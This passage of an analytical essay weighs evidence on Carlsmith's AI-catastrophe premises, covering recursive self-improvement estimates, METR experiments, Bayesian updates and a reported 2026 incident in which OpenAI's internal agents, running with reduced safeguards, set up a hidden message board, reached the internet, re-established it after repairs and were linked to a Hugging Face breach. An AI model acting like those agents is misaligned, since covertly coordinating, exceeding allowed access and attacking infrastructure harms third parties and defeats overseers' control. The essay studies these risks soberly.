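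The incident gives much less support to his fourth premise, that deployed systems will cause over a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power. The model mainly responsible was an internal model that OpenAI never intended to release, and it was running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI reports no effect on its products or its customers' data. CyberScoop quotes the company's finding that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software.

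That is evidence for the sceptic, although it comes from OpenAI, whose products are in question, and METR did not set out to check the company's report. How much it matters also depends on how often people use the systems. If a model misbehaved in one run in 1,000 and safeguards cut this to one in 100,000, ten million runs would still include about 100 failures. Most would probably be minor, but someone estimating the chance of a trillion-dollar failure would need to know how severe the worst ones could be.

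### Whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration

A rapid acceleration in AI matters mainly for Carlsmith's fifth premise, that humanity permanently loses power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an acceleration as self-sustaining if AI systems are enough to make AI progress speed up, even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed. Fully automating AI research would not guarantee this, because the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which Thorstad described, could cancel the gains.

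Their calculation measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. It follows one extra index point around a loop:

1. A more capable model makes AI research more productive, by a proportion *x* for each extra point. This is the least certain quantity.
2. More research effort leads to more efficient algorithms, which need less computing power for the same result. Efficiency and research effort have both recently tripled each year, so the calculation assumes that efficiency also rises by the proportion *x*.
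3. More efficient algorithms produce more capable models. Past data suggest that this adds about 6.5*x* points to the index.

If 6.5*x* is more than 1, each point leads to more than one further point and progress accelerates by itself. The threshold for *x* is therefore 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

To estimate the current value, Cunningham and colleagues compare two Claude models, released in 2025 and 2026, that are 16 points apart. Anthropic's engineers reported that using Claude had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, well below the threshold. At 15 per cent per point, the engineers would have become more than nine times as productive. The fourfold estimate is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because research also depends on things other than labour, such as computing power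 for experiments. A twofold gain would be only about 4 per cent per point.

The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that algorithms have been improving tenfold each year instead of threefold. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, which is below the 9 per cent. They describe their calibration as very rough, and because the threshold is so sensitive to the estimate used, one should conclude little from the gap between 9 and 15 per cent.

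An experiment by METR gives the sceptic more direct support. The Decoder reports that METR asked six AI models to speed up the training of a small language model, which people had already made about 33 times faster. Each AI model could spend up to $10,000, but they made only small contributions. Human researchers could have achieved a gain of about 4 per cent with that money, based on METR's very uncertain estimate that each further 1 per cent would cost them $2,500. The task was hard because people had already made the easy improvements, but a self-sustaining acceleration would also have to continue after those were gone.

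Some evidence supports the other side. Cunningham and colleagues expect that the effect of each index point on research is rising. They cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests that the company has come to find them much more useful. In an earlier survey by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the chance that the growth of effective computing power would triple by 2029 at 20 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 8 per cent. Only 8 experts and 10 superforecasters took part.

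The estimate of 9 per cent is considerably more likely if no self-sustaining acceleration is under way than if one is. It is much weaker evidence about whether one will begin later. Someone who expects an acceleration in 2032 would also expect a figure below the threshold in 2026, so the Bayes factor for that prediction is close to 1. Two of the paper's authors say in a note for METR (2026) that they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. This is a reason not to dismiss the possibility, but it is not evidence that such an acceleration will happen.

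Cunningham and colleagues also think AI systems may accelerate first at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming. Progress there might not carry over to persuasion, strategy or running a business. If it doesn't, even a fast acceleration would support Carlsmith's fifth premise less than a broad one would.

### Permanent loss of human control

No AI system has taken power from humanity, so there is no direct evidence that a large failure would escalate until people permanently lost control. There are only smaller events that show how people detect and correct failures, and the Hugging Face incident is the best documented of these.

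Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related problem in early July did not know how significant this was. They repaired the affected system and restarted the tests, but the agents re-established their message board within hours. OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed it.

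OpenAI then contained the problem by stopping the tests, locking away the model mainly responsible, delaying its most advanced training runs and tightening its safeguards. It also ran an automatic review system on records from the incident and found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions, although detecting a known failure is easier than detecting an unknown one. OpenAI's response supports Carlsmith's expectation that people will respond to serious failures. Cunningham and colleagues mention public opposition as a further obstacle to runaway progress. Local protests led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

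The successful containment is weak evidence against the fifth premise. People would almost certainly have contained an incident like this one if they are going to keep control of AI, but they would very probably have contained it even if they are going to lose control decades later, when AI systems are far more powerful. If these probabilities are 0.99 and 0.95, the Bayes factor against the premise is only 1.04. The slow detection is weak evidence for the premise, since it would be more surprising if oversight were generally good.

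One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last one. This is an informed opinion about future systems that the evidence from July does not settle. The Decoder lists questions that METR wants independent investigators to answer after such incidents, including whether the agents would have done something more severe in other circumstances. An answer would bear on the fifth premise much more directly than the attack does, because it would show whether the agents were limited by their own behaviour or only by a lack of opportunity.

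### How far the evidence moves the conclusion

A reader can update Carlsmith's estimates using a Bayes factor of 3 for his first premise, 2 for his third and 1 for the rest. These factors are rough judgments, and the reader has to estimate each later one assuming that the earlier premises are true. The table compares someone who accepts his 40 per cent for the fifth premise with a sceptic who gives it 2 per cent but accepts his other estimates.

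| | Fifth premise at 40% | Fifth premise at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's other estimates | 5.1% | 0.26% |
| After the new evidence | 9.6% | 0.48% |
| If the first four premises were certain | 38% | 1.9% |

The evidence nearly doubles the probability for both readers, but the sceptic's remains below half a per cent. A product of probabilities can never exceed its smallest factor, so evidence about capability or unauthorised behaviour cannot raise her estimate above 2 per cent unless it also changes her mind about the fifth premise. She can therefore watch AI systems improve year after year and still think this route to catastrophe unlikely without being dogmatic. She does need to justify the 2 per cent, however, and the evidence from July 2026 is too weak to support it.

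Further evidence about the first premise would now make little difference to her. A Bayes factor of 10 in its favour would raise her probability for the premise from 85 to 98 per cent, and for the conclusion from 0.48 to 0.55 per cent. The same factor applied to the fifth premise would raise her probability for that premise from 2 to 17 per cent, and for the conclusion from 0.48 to about 4 per cent.
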